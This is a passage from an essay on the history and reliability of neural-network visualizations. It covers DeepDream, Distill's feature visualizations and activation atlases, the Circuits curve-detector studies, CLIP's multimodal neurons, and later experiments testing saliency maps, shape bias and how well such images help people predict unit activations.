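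Google's post followed on June 17, though the page now carries the next day's date. That evening, *teaching the machine to hallucinate*, by moonmilk (2015) on the community site MetaFilter, connected it to "that image of melting squirrels that's been going around lately." The post had 2,324 comments when KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, covered the story. One commenter asked, "Should I be scared?" and another found the research deeply interesting.

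On July 1 the engineers released their code in a second post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka's *DeepDream* (2015), and asked people to tag their results #deepdream. The code depended on Caffe, a program that was hard to install, so others built websites where anyone could upload a photograph. About a month after the first post, Tyka's *Deepdream/Inceptionism* listed seven of them. One site let users set how long the program ran by choosing "a nap" or "a night's sleep". Another already held more than 300,000 images when The Neurocritic (2015), a neuroscience blog, wrote about it in July. Know Your Meme's *Google DeepDream* records an animation that reached Reddit's front page and a scene from the film *Fear and Loathing in Las Vegas* that a YouTube user had put through the program. These numbers indicate how many people saw or made the pictures, but not what they concluded about neural networks.

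The art world took an interest early the next year. Tyka (2016) announced in *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence* an exhibition of 29 works at the Gray Area Foundation for the Arts in San Francisco, with an auction on February 26 and a public symposium the next day. The artist Memo Akten contributed a large print he made from a satellite view of the headquarters of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency. He described it as a portrait of an all-watching eye. DeepDream tends to produce eyes whatever the photograph shows, so the work's point depended on Akten's choice of photograph.

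The print sold for $8,000, as did one other work. Akten's page for it, *All watched over by machines of loving grace* (2015), gives the total raised for the foundation as $97,600. One report on Gray Area's website gives almost $98,000, and another, *Google’s Artificial Brain Is Pumping Out Trippy—And Pricey—Art*, gives roughly $84,000. The organizers said they had worked hard to make sure that visitors would leave with a solid understanding of neural networks, but there is no record of whether visitors did.

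### Dreaming machines in the press

Headline writers liked the idea that the network was dreaming. Popular Science published "These Are What the Google Artificial Intelligence's Dreams Look Like", and The Paris Review's *When Our Machines Dream, They Make Psychedelic Art* described the research as exploring the network's imagination. After the auction, Brueck (2016), in Fortune's *Google's Computers Are Making Thousands as Artists*, asked why Google's bots could make art if art is what makes us human, but went on to explain that researchers and artists had supplied the images. In a report on the sale in Dawn, Akten said Google had made a better "paintbrush" but that the human artist was still essential.

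Google's engineers, as well as journalists, used the language of dreams. Markoff had called the 2012 cat "dreamlike", and in 2015 the engineers labeled some of their pictures "dreams" and named their code DeepDream. They also described the algorithm as a request to the network: "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" This summarizes the weighting by activation well, but it makes the network sound like an artist taking instructions.

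Some articles offered an explanation alongside the metaphor. The Popular Science article calls the pictures "completely original representations of a computer's mind", but it also explains how successive layers pick out edges, shapes and objects. It doesn't mention the effect of the 120 dog breeds among the training categories. Rhizome's article is just as playful, with a joke that machines see through "a kind of fractal prism that puts doggy faces everywhere", but it traces the dog faces to the list of categories. That explanation, unlike the dream metaphor alone, let readers predict that another training set would produce other pictures.

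The computer scientist Jeff Clune drew a conclusion about the brain from the resemblance between DeepDream pictures and drug-induced hallucinations. In *When Robots Hallucinate* (2015), an article in The Atlantic, he said that if the pictures look like what people see on LSD, the brain's machinery is probably "similar in some way to deep neural networks". Clune was an expert who had worked on the fooling images and on *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. He added that he wanted someone to test the idea scientifically "before we put too much stock in it."

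His caution was justified. The evidence was that many people said the pictures resembled hallucinations, but much of what they noticed has simpler explanations. The animals came from ImageNet, and the nested shapes came at least partly from running the program at four sizes. A similarity between brains and networks might still explain the rest, but one would first have to compare the pictures with what people on these drugs see.

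### Readings from the humanities

Spratt complained that the popular press had "incorrectly explained" the pictures as hallucinations or products of an unconscious, distracting people from the pictures' purpose as a research tool. She also blamed computer scientists for using misleading metaphors such as "deep dream". She was interested in how networks and people categorize things. In the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory of prototypes, a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Spratt thought networks might be similar, since they easily recognize a golden retriever but may mistake a Bedlington terrier for a lamb. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but DeepDream is a poor way to test it because it exaggerates whatever a layer responds to. Measuring how often a classifier recognizes typical and unusual dogs would test it more directly.

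Arthur I. Miller, a historian and philosopher of science, was more willing to describe the program in mental terms. He asked whether it had opened up "the machine's unconscious" and let people see its dreams. He didn't quite answer, though he was sure that it gave access to the hidden layers. But a layer is called hidden only because it is neither the input nor the output, and anyone who runs the network can read every number in it. Miller also wrote that the machine apparently saw spiders in the background of the cat picture, where people had not. But the program could have produced them from a very slight response to the background. Part of it may have weakly activated a spider-like pattern, which the program would have amplified over many steps. In ordinary use, the network might have given that activation almost no weight.

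The artist and writer Hito Steyerl was interested in what the pictures revealed about the companies that build such systems. In *A Sea of Data* (2016), she called DeepDream a case of apophenia, the perception of patterns in random data. She thought it made visible "the unconscious of prosumer networks" and that its innumerable eyes stood for surveillance of the people who upload and look at images. She connected this to intelligence agencies that search phone records for terrorists and may find patterns that aren't there.

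Steyerl's account of apophenia fits the algorithm well, since DeepDream applies learned patterns whether or not they belong in the image. Her interpretation of the eyes is harder to defend as a claim about the network. A network trained on animal photographs learns to detect eyes because animals have them, and the same program produces architecture when the network is trained on the Places dataset. She also wrote that the eyes came from pure noise, but the pictures in Google's post that started from noise were made with the Places network. Her essay's point about how companies use pattern recognition doesn't depend on these details.

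Hawranke and Scherffig keep closer to the training data, but they also relate the structure of its categories to older Western attempts to classify nature. ImageNet took these categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree. Dog breeds suit such a scheme unusually well because kennel clubs have standardized them. They conclude that the networks did not learn to detect breeds but "became embodiments of how we depict them."

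The first half of that conclusion is too strong, since training rewarded the networks for telling breeds apart. The second half is more convincing. A classifier learns from photographs, so it also picks up photographers' habits. Offert and Bell's picture of the "sunglasses" class, for example, contained reflected landscapes. Hawranke and Scherffig also speculate that the organizers chose dogs partly because they are cute, but the organizers' stated reason was that breeds are hard to tell apart.

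Offert and Bell themselves argue that the training data can't explain everything about these pictures. In their account, a convolutional network has its own way of representing objects, which they call its perceptual topology. It assigns different parts of an object to different units and reuses those units for other objects, so it doesn't need to keep the parts together. This could explain why DeepDream scatters eyes and snouts across a picture instead of drawing whole dogs, which the 120 dog breeds in the training data don't explain. The algorithm probably contributes too, because it rewards high activation anywhere in the image and has no term for putting the parts in the right places.

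*Sensory Optimization* (2019) proposes thinking of the pictures as art for the network instead of art for people. They are intense stimuli for a classifier, as a caricature is for a person, but they lack overall coherence and emotional expression. The comparison has the advantage of assuming only that some images activate a network much more strongly than ordinary photographs do, not that the network dreams or has an unconscious.

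### What happened to the researchers

DeepDream drew some people into the field. Mordvintsev told Bailey that many people had said they got into machine learning and computer vision after seeing it, and that some had written that they decided to do a Ph.D. because of it. Klingemann described the leaked creature on Reddit as a sign that "something very different was coming our way". When the code came out, he learned to install Caffe and overcame his dislike of Python. He then tried to get away from the puppyslugs by training his own networks and by switching off some of a network's activations, which he called "neural lobotomy". By early 2016, Tyka could also point to courses on machine learning and art at the University of London and New York University. Other techniques for making pictures with networks had appeared by then, however, and may have contributed as much.

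These recollections come from people who liked DeepDream enough to write to its inventor or build a career on it, and nobody counted how many others lost interest. They are good evidence that the pictures attracted people to the subject, but they don't show whether those people came to understand networks better or had to unlearn something first.

Mordvintsev told Bailey that he had paid little attention to the public excitement in 2015 because he wanted a deeper understanding of how things were working. He added, "But I can't say that after three years of research that I understand it." By then he and Olah had gone back to making pictures of single units.

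## 2017–2021: Distill, activation atlases and the study of circuits

In November 2017, Mordvintsev, Olah and Ludwig Schubert published new pictures of single units in the Distill article *Feature Visualization*. Distill was an online machine learning journal whose articles could contain interactive figures. Over the next four years it also published a method for picturing a whole layer at once, and a series of articles whose authors spent months testing what ten units detect.

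### A journal built around figures

According to Wikipedia's article on *Distill*, Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and the startup investor Y Combinator established the journal in March 2017. Olah and Shan Carter, a software engineer at Google, were among its editors. They thought explanations and visualizations suffered because institutions did not count them as scientific publications, and that a peer-reviewed journal might change this. Kent Anderson, who wrote for a blog about scholarly publishing, argued that *Distill* needed an editorial board and a layer of management to be a true academic journal. Downes replied that people already took it seriously.

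In an August 2018 editorial, Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers. It had published only 12 papers, which had been cited 23 times each on average. Some articles linked to notebooks, web pages where readers could rerun and change the authors' code. More than 6,000 people had opened one, about 3% of those who viewed the articles with such links, while the rest saw only what the authors had prepared.

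Mordvintsev wrote the original code for *Feature Visualization*, and he, Olah and Schubert turned it into a free library called Lucid. A user names a layer and a channel, and Lucid optimizes an image for that channel, applying shifts, rotations and other constraints by default. People no longer had to work out the constraints themselves. But anyone who kept the defaults also adopted the three researchers' choices about how such a picture should look, which had been the subject of the debate about regularization.

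### Edges, textures, patterns, parts, objects

*Feature Visualization* opens with a row of synthesized images from successive layers of GoogLeNet, labeled edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects. The article's subtitle is "How neural networks build up their understanding of images".

The figure shows a few channels out of the hundreds in each layer, so it is good evidence that some channels have pictures like these. It can't establish that each layer contains one kind of thing, or that the network builds each kind out of the one before, though a viewer may conclude both. The researchers published images for every channel in an appendix so that readers could see how typical the chosen ones were. Some channels don't fit the scheme. The unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, for example, is in one of the later layers but represents no single kind of object.

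The labels also involve some judgment. Cammarata and colleagues found curve detectors in four successive layers. One unit in the last of these layers looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues cited this unit as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. The figure also doesn't show the weights between layers, which one has to examine to tell whether a network builds parts into objects. Later experiments tested whether such networks recognize objects mainly by texture.

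The figure gave a memorable illustration of an older idea, that simple features combine into complicated ones. Erhan and colleagues had expected to see this in 2009, and Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Thread*, call it "the original narrative of deep learning".

Teachers soon used the Distill articles. Lecture slides from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, show an image from *Feature Visualization* emerging from noise over 2,048 steps, then go on to its 2018 sequel, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Fang's *Summary of Paper* presented the sequel to a reading group at the University of Virginia, and a Uruguayan university lists it as a course resource. The files for a Princeton course include a later Distill essay, Olah and colleagues' *Zoom In*. These materials don't show how many students saw the figure with the five labels, or whether those students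 took it as a summary of the evidence or as a selection.

### How to build an activation atlas

Pictures of single units don't show how units work together. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, compared units to the letters of the alphabet, which tell a reader much less about English than its words do. They wanted to picture the combinations of activations that occur in a layer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had done this for one photograph at a time, and the activation atlas did it for a million.

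To collect activations, the program runs a million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through GoogLeNet, up to one layer. The network applies that layer's channels at hundreds of positions in each photograph. The program picks one position at random, away from the edges, and records every channel's output there, which may be a list of 512 numbers.

An atlas can only show what this sample contains. Suppose an object appears in one photograph in 10,000 and occupies one position out of 200. Then 100 of the million photographs contain it, but the program has only about a 39% chance of recording it at least once. The sample also reflects who and what people photographed. Carter and colleagues noticed that the people in their atlas had nearly uniform skin color, and suspected that the training photographs caused this.

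A program called UMAP then places the million lists on a plane so that similar lists tend to be close together. It can't preserve all the distances, because a plane has only two dimensions. Suppose the activations for fur, water, text and fruit are all equally different from one another. Four points on a plane can't all be equally far apart. The most even arrangement is a square, whose diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides, so two pairs will look less related than the others even though the activations are equally different. The distortion is much worse with hundreds of dimensions and thousands of kinds of activation.

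Closeness on the map is therefore some evidence of similarity, but the distance between far-apart regions means very little. Carter and colleagues traced paths across the map, for example from water to beach to rocky cliffs, and warned that they did not know how these paths ran in the original space. They also wrote that the map can be very sensitive to UMAP's settings, and that another program, t-SNE, could produce a different one.

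In a post on Google's blog under the same title, Carter (2019) wrote that one layer had a vague "mammalian" area and that the next had "disentangled" animals from people. That may be true, but UMAP laid out each layer separately, so the gap between animals and people in the second map could come from the layout. Measuring the distances between animals and people in the original activations, before UMAP flattened them, would be a better test.

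Nobody can look at a million points, so the researchers divided the map into cells, like the bins of a histogram. Large cells combine dissimilar activations, while small ones give more pictures than a viewer can take in. The researchers also tried grouping the activations in the original space with standard clustering programs, which keeps the center of each group close to activations the network really produces. They preferred the grid partly because it allows zooming, and partly because the pictures from clustering were "subjectively worse and less interpretable". The look of the pictures therefore influenced the choice of method, as it had with regularizers.

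**Averaging.** For each cell, the program averages all the lists that fall inside it. An average may resemble none of the activations that went into it. Suppose a cell contains equal numbers of two kinds of activation:

(10, 0) from fur and (0, 10) from brick

An activation atlas draws each cell's picture from the average of the activations in that cell. If half the photographs in a cell have activations of (10, 0) on two channels and the other half have (0, 10), the average is (5, 5), although no photograph activated both channels. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that averaging can hide important features if the cells are the wrong size. They also observed that sand and water have separate pictures in a middle layer but share one in the last layer, and interpreted this as two ideas fusing into one activation. Averaging separate activations could produce the same picture.

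**Synthesizing an image.** Finally the program computes an image whose activations point in the same direction as the average. If v is the average and h is the list of activations that the image produces, the score to maximize is

(h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

The first factor is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, and the second is the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 when they have the same proportions. For v = (5, 5), an image with activations (20, 0) gets 100 from the first factor and an image with (8, 8) gets 80, so without the cosine, pure fur would score higher. With n = 1, the scores become 71 and 80, and fur mixed with brick scores higher. The cosine makes the picture match the average more closely, even when no photograph produced that average. The usual constraints then make the picture recognizable, but it doesn't show whether the cell held one kind of activation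 or two.

Many cells also have a class label. For each class, the program multiplies every activation by the rate at which the class score rises with it, adds up the results and averages these sums over the cell. It then labels the cell with the class that has the highest average. This calculation is straightforward in the last layer before the scores, because the scores are a linear function of the activations there. In earlier layers it is an approximation, and the researchers described some early labels as chaotic.

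### A baseball, some noodles and a locomotive

The atlas of a middle layer shows animal heads near fur, legs near the ground they stand on, and sand near water. This matches what people would expect, which makes the atlas pleasant to browse but hard to learn from, because a viewer can come up with a plausible explanation for almost any arrangement after seeing it.

Carter and colleagues also made smaller atlases to compare two classes. They kept the activations that contributed most to either class and arranged them from left to right by how much more they contributed to one than to the other. They found activations that seemed out of place, guessed what the network was doing, and tested the guess by pasting an object into a photograph to see whether the classification changed.

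| Photograph | Object pasted in | Expected new class | The researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | Steam locomotive | Scuba diver | The network uses its locomotive detectors for air tanks |
| Grey whale | Baseball | Great white shark | One detector responds to red stitching and to a shark's teeth and mouth |
| Frying pan | Noodles | Wok | Woks appear with noodles more often than frying pans do |

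Adding a small baseball to the picture of the grey whale made the network classify it as a great white shark. When the researchers enlarged the baseball, "baseball" became the top class. Adding noodles had less effect on the frying pan they tried first. They thought this was reasonable, since the noodle pictures were nearer the middle of that map.

They then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the classification to the expected class about 40% of the time, or about half the time when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph. In its announcement, OpenAI reported 45% for the noodles and up to 93% for some other patches.

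These results are much better evidence than the map because the researchers did not control the network's answer. It could have kept classifying the whale correctly or switched to any of 998 other classes. If their reading of the atlas had been wrong, there would have been no particular reason for a baseball to change the answer to great white shark. However, a grey whale is easily mistaken for a great white shark anyway, and covering part of the whale might have been enough to cause the error. The researchers checked for this by pasting in patches of random noise for comparison.

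The explanations have less support than the predictions. The experiment shows that baseballs raise the score for sharks, but it doesn't show that the stitching is why. The same detector also contributed to other kinds of ball, so one could paste in a tennis ball and see whether it worked as well. The researchers only suspected that the training set had more woks with noodles, and did not report counting them.

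It is also unclear how much the pictures contributed. The atlas labeled the odd activations "steam locomotive", "baseball" and "carbonara", so someone who read only the labels might have thought of the same objects. The researchers didn't compare people who saw the pictures with people who saw only the labels.

The Distill article describes three comparisons in detail. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and the article doesn't say how many pairs the researchers examined without finding anything. It does say that not every comparison reveals patches that can fool the network, that not every picture has an effect, and that they tested only one network. It adds that another approach would probably be better for finding such patches systematically. OpenAI's announcement was more confident. It said the atlases had worked better than expected and gave "increased optimism" that researchers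 could interpret vision models "in a strong sense". The Distill article says that atlases are inadequate for helping researchers improve their models, partly because comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks reveals little.

Reporters covered the atlas as a way to see inside the "black box". The Verge's story mentioned deaths involving self-driving cars and repeated Carter's comparison with letters. VentureBeat interviewed Olah and Carter. Carter said the atlases made structures already known to researchers "visual and understandable to the average person", but nobody tested whether average people understood them.

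VentureBeat's account improved on most coverage of Google's cat by giving the success rates of two in five and one in two. It also kept the "potentially" in the explanation of the noodles. But it described the locomotive experiment backwards, saying that the researchers pasted a locomotive into a picture of a scuba diver and the network still ranked "scuba diver" among its top five answers. They had started with a picture of a snorkel and wanted the network to answer "scuba diver", so a reader of VentureBeat would have mistaken a success for a failure. The story also described regions of the map blending into one another without mentioning that distances on it are unreliable.

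### Seven arguments about curves

A year later, Olah and several colleagues at OpenAI began a series of Distill articles called Circuits. The first, *Zoom In*, proposed that networks consist of understandable features, that the weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It called these claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

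Cammarata and colleagues knew that many researchers doubted the first claim. They chose curve detectors as a test case because these are a modest step beyond edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts, and because a program can draw as many curves as an experimenter wants. They studied ten units in one layer of GoogLeNet, each for curves at a different angle, and focused on one of them for the tests that took manual work. *Zoom In* lists seven arguments that such units really detect curves.

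| Evidence | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized images | Optimized images for the unit, also while rewarding variety | Curves every time |
| Photographs | Sampled photographs at many levels of activation | Good curves at the top, imperfect ones lower down |
| Drawn shapes | Varied angle, radius, color and background | Strong activation only for curves near the unit's preferred angle |
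| Rotation | Rotated photographs that activated a unit | The unit's activation faded and the next unit's rose |
| Incoming weights | Examined the connections from earlier units | Small curve detectors arranged along a larger curve |
| Outgoing weights | Traced which later units use the unit | Detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| Handmade weights | Wrote their own weights for detecting curves | Activations much like those of the learned units |

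This approach is strong because different tests would expose different mistakes. If the unit had been a clock detector, its top photographs would still have shown clocks, but a plain drawn arc would not have activated it. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the handmade version, which approximately matched the learned units across a range of angles and radii. Someone who had misunderstood how the units work would probably not have achieved that match.

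Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing angle and images with no curve. Nearly all the images that activated the unit strongly contained suitable curves, which supports the claim that the unit is selective for curves at high activations. The evidence on sensitivity is weaker. After the researchers adjusted for how common each level of activation is, most of the images he had labeled as curves activated the unit only weakly or not at all. They thought this was at least partly due to labeling error, and declined to publish a figure for how many curves the unit detects.

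Their reason was that after hundreds of images Cammarata began to see afterimages of curves and could no longer trust his eyes to judge faint ones. They then made pictures of what had activated the unit in the disputed images, found subtle curves, and wrote that in these cases the unit seemed to be "a superhuman curve detector". It may be one, but if the unit's own activations help to decide whether an image contains a curve, the test can hardly show that the unit is wrong. Having several other people label the images would have been a fairer check. The researchers themselves reported another weakness, that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

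*Feature Visualization* said that its technique of synthesizing images would never give a satisfactory understanding "by itself". Cammarata and colleagues worried about how units behave at ordinary levels of activation, and wrote that "there's no substitute" for looking at a unit's responses to real images. But they also considered synthesized images and photographs together strong evidence, and said they had understood the basics of the curve units at first glance.

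The initial interpretation of the curve units was correct, but curves were an easy case. Even so, the researchers spent months on these units after expecting to need a week. They also studied a unit that seems to detect dogs' heads from any angle, and acknowledged that some of the same tests take a lot of effort for such units. Skeptics doubted these higher-level features most, so thorough testing was mostly missing where it would have been most useful. Bocini (2025) found that researchers still commonly judged their understanding of a neuron by its selectivity, and that systematic ways of combining several tests remained underdeveloped.

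Studying weights revealed things that pictures of single units could not. In a middle layer, Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this information over several units that mostly detect dogs. A unit that responds to both cars and dogs therefore need not mean that the network confuses them, because the earlier layer had already distinguished them. The researchers thought that this mixing saves units and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

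A claim about a circuit is also falsifiable, since someone who understands the weights should be able to predict the effect of editing them. The evidence that different networks learn the same features was weaker. The researchers had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two other classifiers, and called this evidence anecdotal.

### Microscope and the Spider-Man neuron

OpenAI released the website Microscope in April 2020, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. It displayed synthesized images and top-activating examples for individual units, so visitors could look up a unit in seconds without running code. This made selective presentation easier to detect, because anyone could compare a published unit with its neighbors. But the site mainly showed what a unit does at its highest activations.

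The name matches a comparison in *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues wrote that microscopes languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published his drawings, and that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result that changed the world. They offered the comparison to colleagues who worried that interpretability research was not scientific enough. It fits top-activating examples better than synthesized images, because a microscope forms its image from light that the specimen transmits or reflects, whereas the constraints on a synthesized image partly determine how it looks.

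In March 2021 OpenAI added CLIP, a network that learns from pairs of images and captions collected from the internet, to Microscope. One part of CLIP processes images, another processes text, and the two are trained together to match each image to its caption. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the units in the image part. Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov had used top-activating examples, not a synthesized image, to find one that responds to Spider-Man. It responds to photographs of someone in the costume, to comics and drawings, to spiders, and to an image of the written word "spider". A unit that detects people's faces in GoogLeNet, an earlier network, responds to neither drawings nor text.

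The researchers compared the unit to neurons in human patients that respond to Halle Berry's face, to drawings of her and to her written name. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* called the resemblance remarkable and suggested that brains and networks might share a mechanism of abstraction. The Decoder's headline made a stronger claim. The Distill article was more careful, saying that the term "concept neurons" might encourage people to overinterpret these units. It also said that they are not grandmother neurons, because they respond to associated things as well. The unit for Barack Obama, for example, responds more weakly to Michelle Obama. The researchers preferred to think of each unit as representing a topic. CLIP represents most of the people it recognizes with combinations of units, not with a separate unit for each person.

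To estimate how common interpretable units are, the researchers examined a sample of 50 units. They judged 38 interpretable, nine polysemantic and three neither. Allowing for the small sample, the interpretable share would be between 64% and 88%. This is a better basis for a general claim than hand-picked examples, but the researchers made the judgments themselves, and an interpretable unit is not necessarily selective.

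"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" (2021) examined a few units in CLIP more closely, using more than 1,500 labeled images. For the unit that responds to Donald Trump, more than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to him. Another unit was associated with East Africa. The images that activated it most strongly mostly showed flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are much more common, the unit seemed to respond mostly to people's ethnicity. Looking only at the top-activating images would have made it look like a unit for geography and hidden a possible source of bias.

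A catalog of units also omits anything that no single unit represents. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but they could not find a San Francisco unit.

As with the atlas, the most persuasive result was a prediction. If the units respond to written words as well as to objects, writing on an image should mislead the network. The researchers put the word "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. They also drew dollar signs on a photograph of a dog, which activated a unit for finance and led CLIP to answer "piggy bank". *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* later traced how units affect CLIP's output through later parts of the network, and found that each unit had a significant effect of this kind on fewer than 2% of images. Many of these units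 may therefore matter a great deal for a few images and very little for the rest.

### The end of the journal

Distill stopped accepting new papers on July 2, 2021, four months after it published the article on CLIP. Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might become permanent and explained that its volunteer editors had burned out. They had spent 50 hours or more on some early articles, helping authors with diagrams and writing, and then had to decide whether to accept those articles. None of the reasons given concerned the reliability of the pictures.

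Critics also objected that Distill published too much by its own editors. Two editors, Olah and Carter, worked on both the atlas and Circuits. The journal brought in outside editors for such papers, including Ian Goodfellow for *Feature Visualization* and Phillip Isola for the atlas. Distill's editors defended these articles as valuable to readers, but concluded that a journal was the wrong structure if it made them look corrupt.

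Distill's editors had also stopped believing that a journal would win recognition for interactive articles. Institutions open to the format took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and the rest had not changed their minds. The main obstacles were the effort each article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills it required. The editors advised authors to publish on their own websites and left Distill's template free for anyone to use.

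## 2018–2025: experiments that tested the pictures

While Distill was publishing articles, other researchers began to test what people can learn from pictures of networks. Some altered a network and checked whether the picture changed too. Others asked volunteers to predict a unit's activation using a picture, or followed a synthesized image through the network layer by layer.

### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

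One of the earliest tests concerned heatmaps, also called saliency maps. A heatmap explains a single decision rather than a unit, by marking the pixels of a photograph that supposedly mattered most to the network's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided BackProp calculates almost the same thing but discards negative values on the way back through the network. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer to mark whole regions, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM and Guided BackProp heatmaps together.

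Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a heatmap can explain a network's decision only if it depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, with random numbers, step by step from the output to the input. After each step they made new heatmaps for the same photograph of a junco, a small bird. By the end nothing the network had learned was left. The gradient and GradCAM heatmaps had changed, but the Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM heatmaps were almost the same as before.

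In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten zero might be labeled "seven". They trained networks until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had learned nothing about what distinguishes a zero from other digits. Guided BackProp still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer, and a viewer could easily find that explanation plausible.

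Adebayo and colleagues found that the heatmaps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that involves no learning. The outline of a bird in a heatmap can come from the photograph alone, though a viewer may take it as evidence that the network relied on the bird.

Two other methods gave mixed results. The bird remained visible in their heatmaps after the researchers had randomized several groups of layers, but a correlation that accounted for whether each pixel counted for or against the answer fell to zero almost immediately. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also notes this disagreement between the correlation and the visual impression, and says only two of the tested methods fully passed.

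Failing the test is strong evidence that a heatmap can't explain what a network has learned. Passing it proves much less, because a program that colored the pixels at random would also pass if it used the network's weights to generate the random numbers.

### Shape or texture

Many researchers believed that classifiers combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, as the figure in *Feature Visualization* seemed to illustrate. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) calls this the shape hypothesis and lists visualizations that highlight parts of objects among the evidence for it. But other studies had found that networks could still classify images whose overall shape had been destroyed, so Geirhos and colleagues tested the hypothesis by observing how networks behaved.

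They used a program that repaints one image in the style of another to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They had chosen the original objects and textures so that all four of their networks recognized them. People and networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. The instructions told people that there was no right or wrong answer. The score, called shape bias, is

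shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Most people recognized an image of a cat with elephant skin as a cat, but ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. GoogLeNet, the network behind most of Distill's pictures, classified images by texture more than twice as often as by shape when the two conflicted.

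Despite this result, the pictures may still have been right about what activates the units. A synthesized image of a whole object shows that its shape and texture together raise the activation, but not which of them the network relies on when only one is present. The fur unit in *Feature Visualization*, which at first looked like a detector for dogs' heads, had already shown how easily a viewer can mistake a texture for an object.

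Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks rely on texture because it is enough to classify ImageNet photographs. They tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. Its top five predictions included the right class for 70% of ImageNet photographs. When they trained and tested the same type of network on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, the figure fell to 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images reached 79%, and its shape bias was 81%, up from 22% when trained on the original photographs. This is good evidence that the reliance on texture came largely from the training images and not from the type of network.

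Some newer models also have a much higher shape bias than the networks of 2018. Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that a vision model with 22 billion parameters had a shape bias of 87%. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a training scheme modeled on how human vision develops, and uses shape bias to evaluate it.

But a high shape-bias score is hard to interpret. The score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, so a network that gave 40 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 1,230 others would score 80%. A network can also raise its score by ignoring texture, without getting any better at recognizing shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the conflicting texture from the background of the images raised ordinary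 networks' shape bias about as much as training on repainted images had raised that of other networks. The objects' shapes were the same in both versions, so the score must depend on more than how well a network represents shape.

The texture cue also sometimes contains shape information. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows test images in which outlines from the texture image are still visible. Many of the original textures for manufactured objects were repeated copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. A network that labels one of these images "bottle" may be recognizing the shape of a small bottle. The 2018 scores may therefore overstate the networks' reliance on texture in some categories, though this probably can't explain the whole gap between 22% and 96%.

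### Which photograph activates the unit?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were the first to measure how well synthesized images help people to predict the activations of units inside a network. Their experiment worked like this:

1. The researchers chose a channel of GoogLeNet and showed a volunteer nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly.
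2. The images were either synthesized with the method from *Feature Visualization* or taken from ImageNet. In a third condition the volunteer saw no such examples.
3. The volunteer then saw two new photographs, one from the very top of the channel's activation range and one from the very bottom, and chose the one that activated it more.

The ten volunteers in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with synthesized images and 92% with photographs. Without any examples, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who guessed whenever they didn't know the answer would need to know it in 64% of the trials to score 82%, and in 84% to score 92%. With photographs, people were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

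The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they did better than the synthesized images. In a second experiment, with 23 volunteers, the difference was even larger, with scores of 91% for photographs and 72% for synthesized images. The score for photographs was almost the same as in the first experiment, but the score for synthesized images was ten points lower, so the earlier 82% may be a generous estimate. With one example instead of 18, the scores were 73% for photographs and 64% for synthesized images. Familiarity with neural networks made no significant difference.

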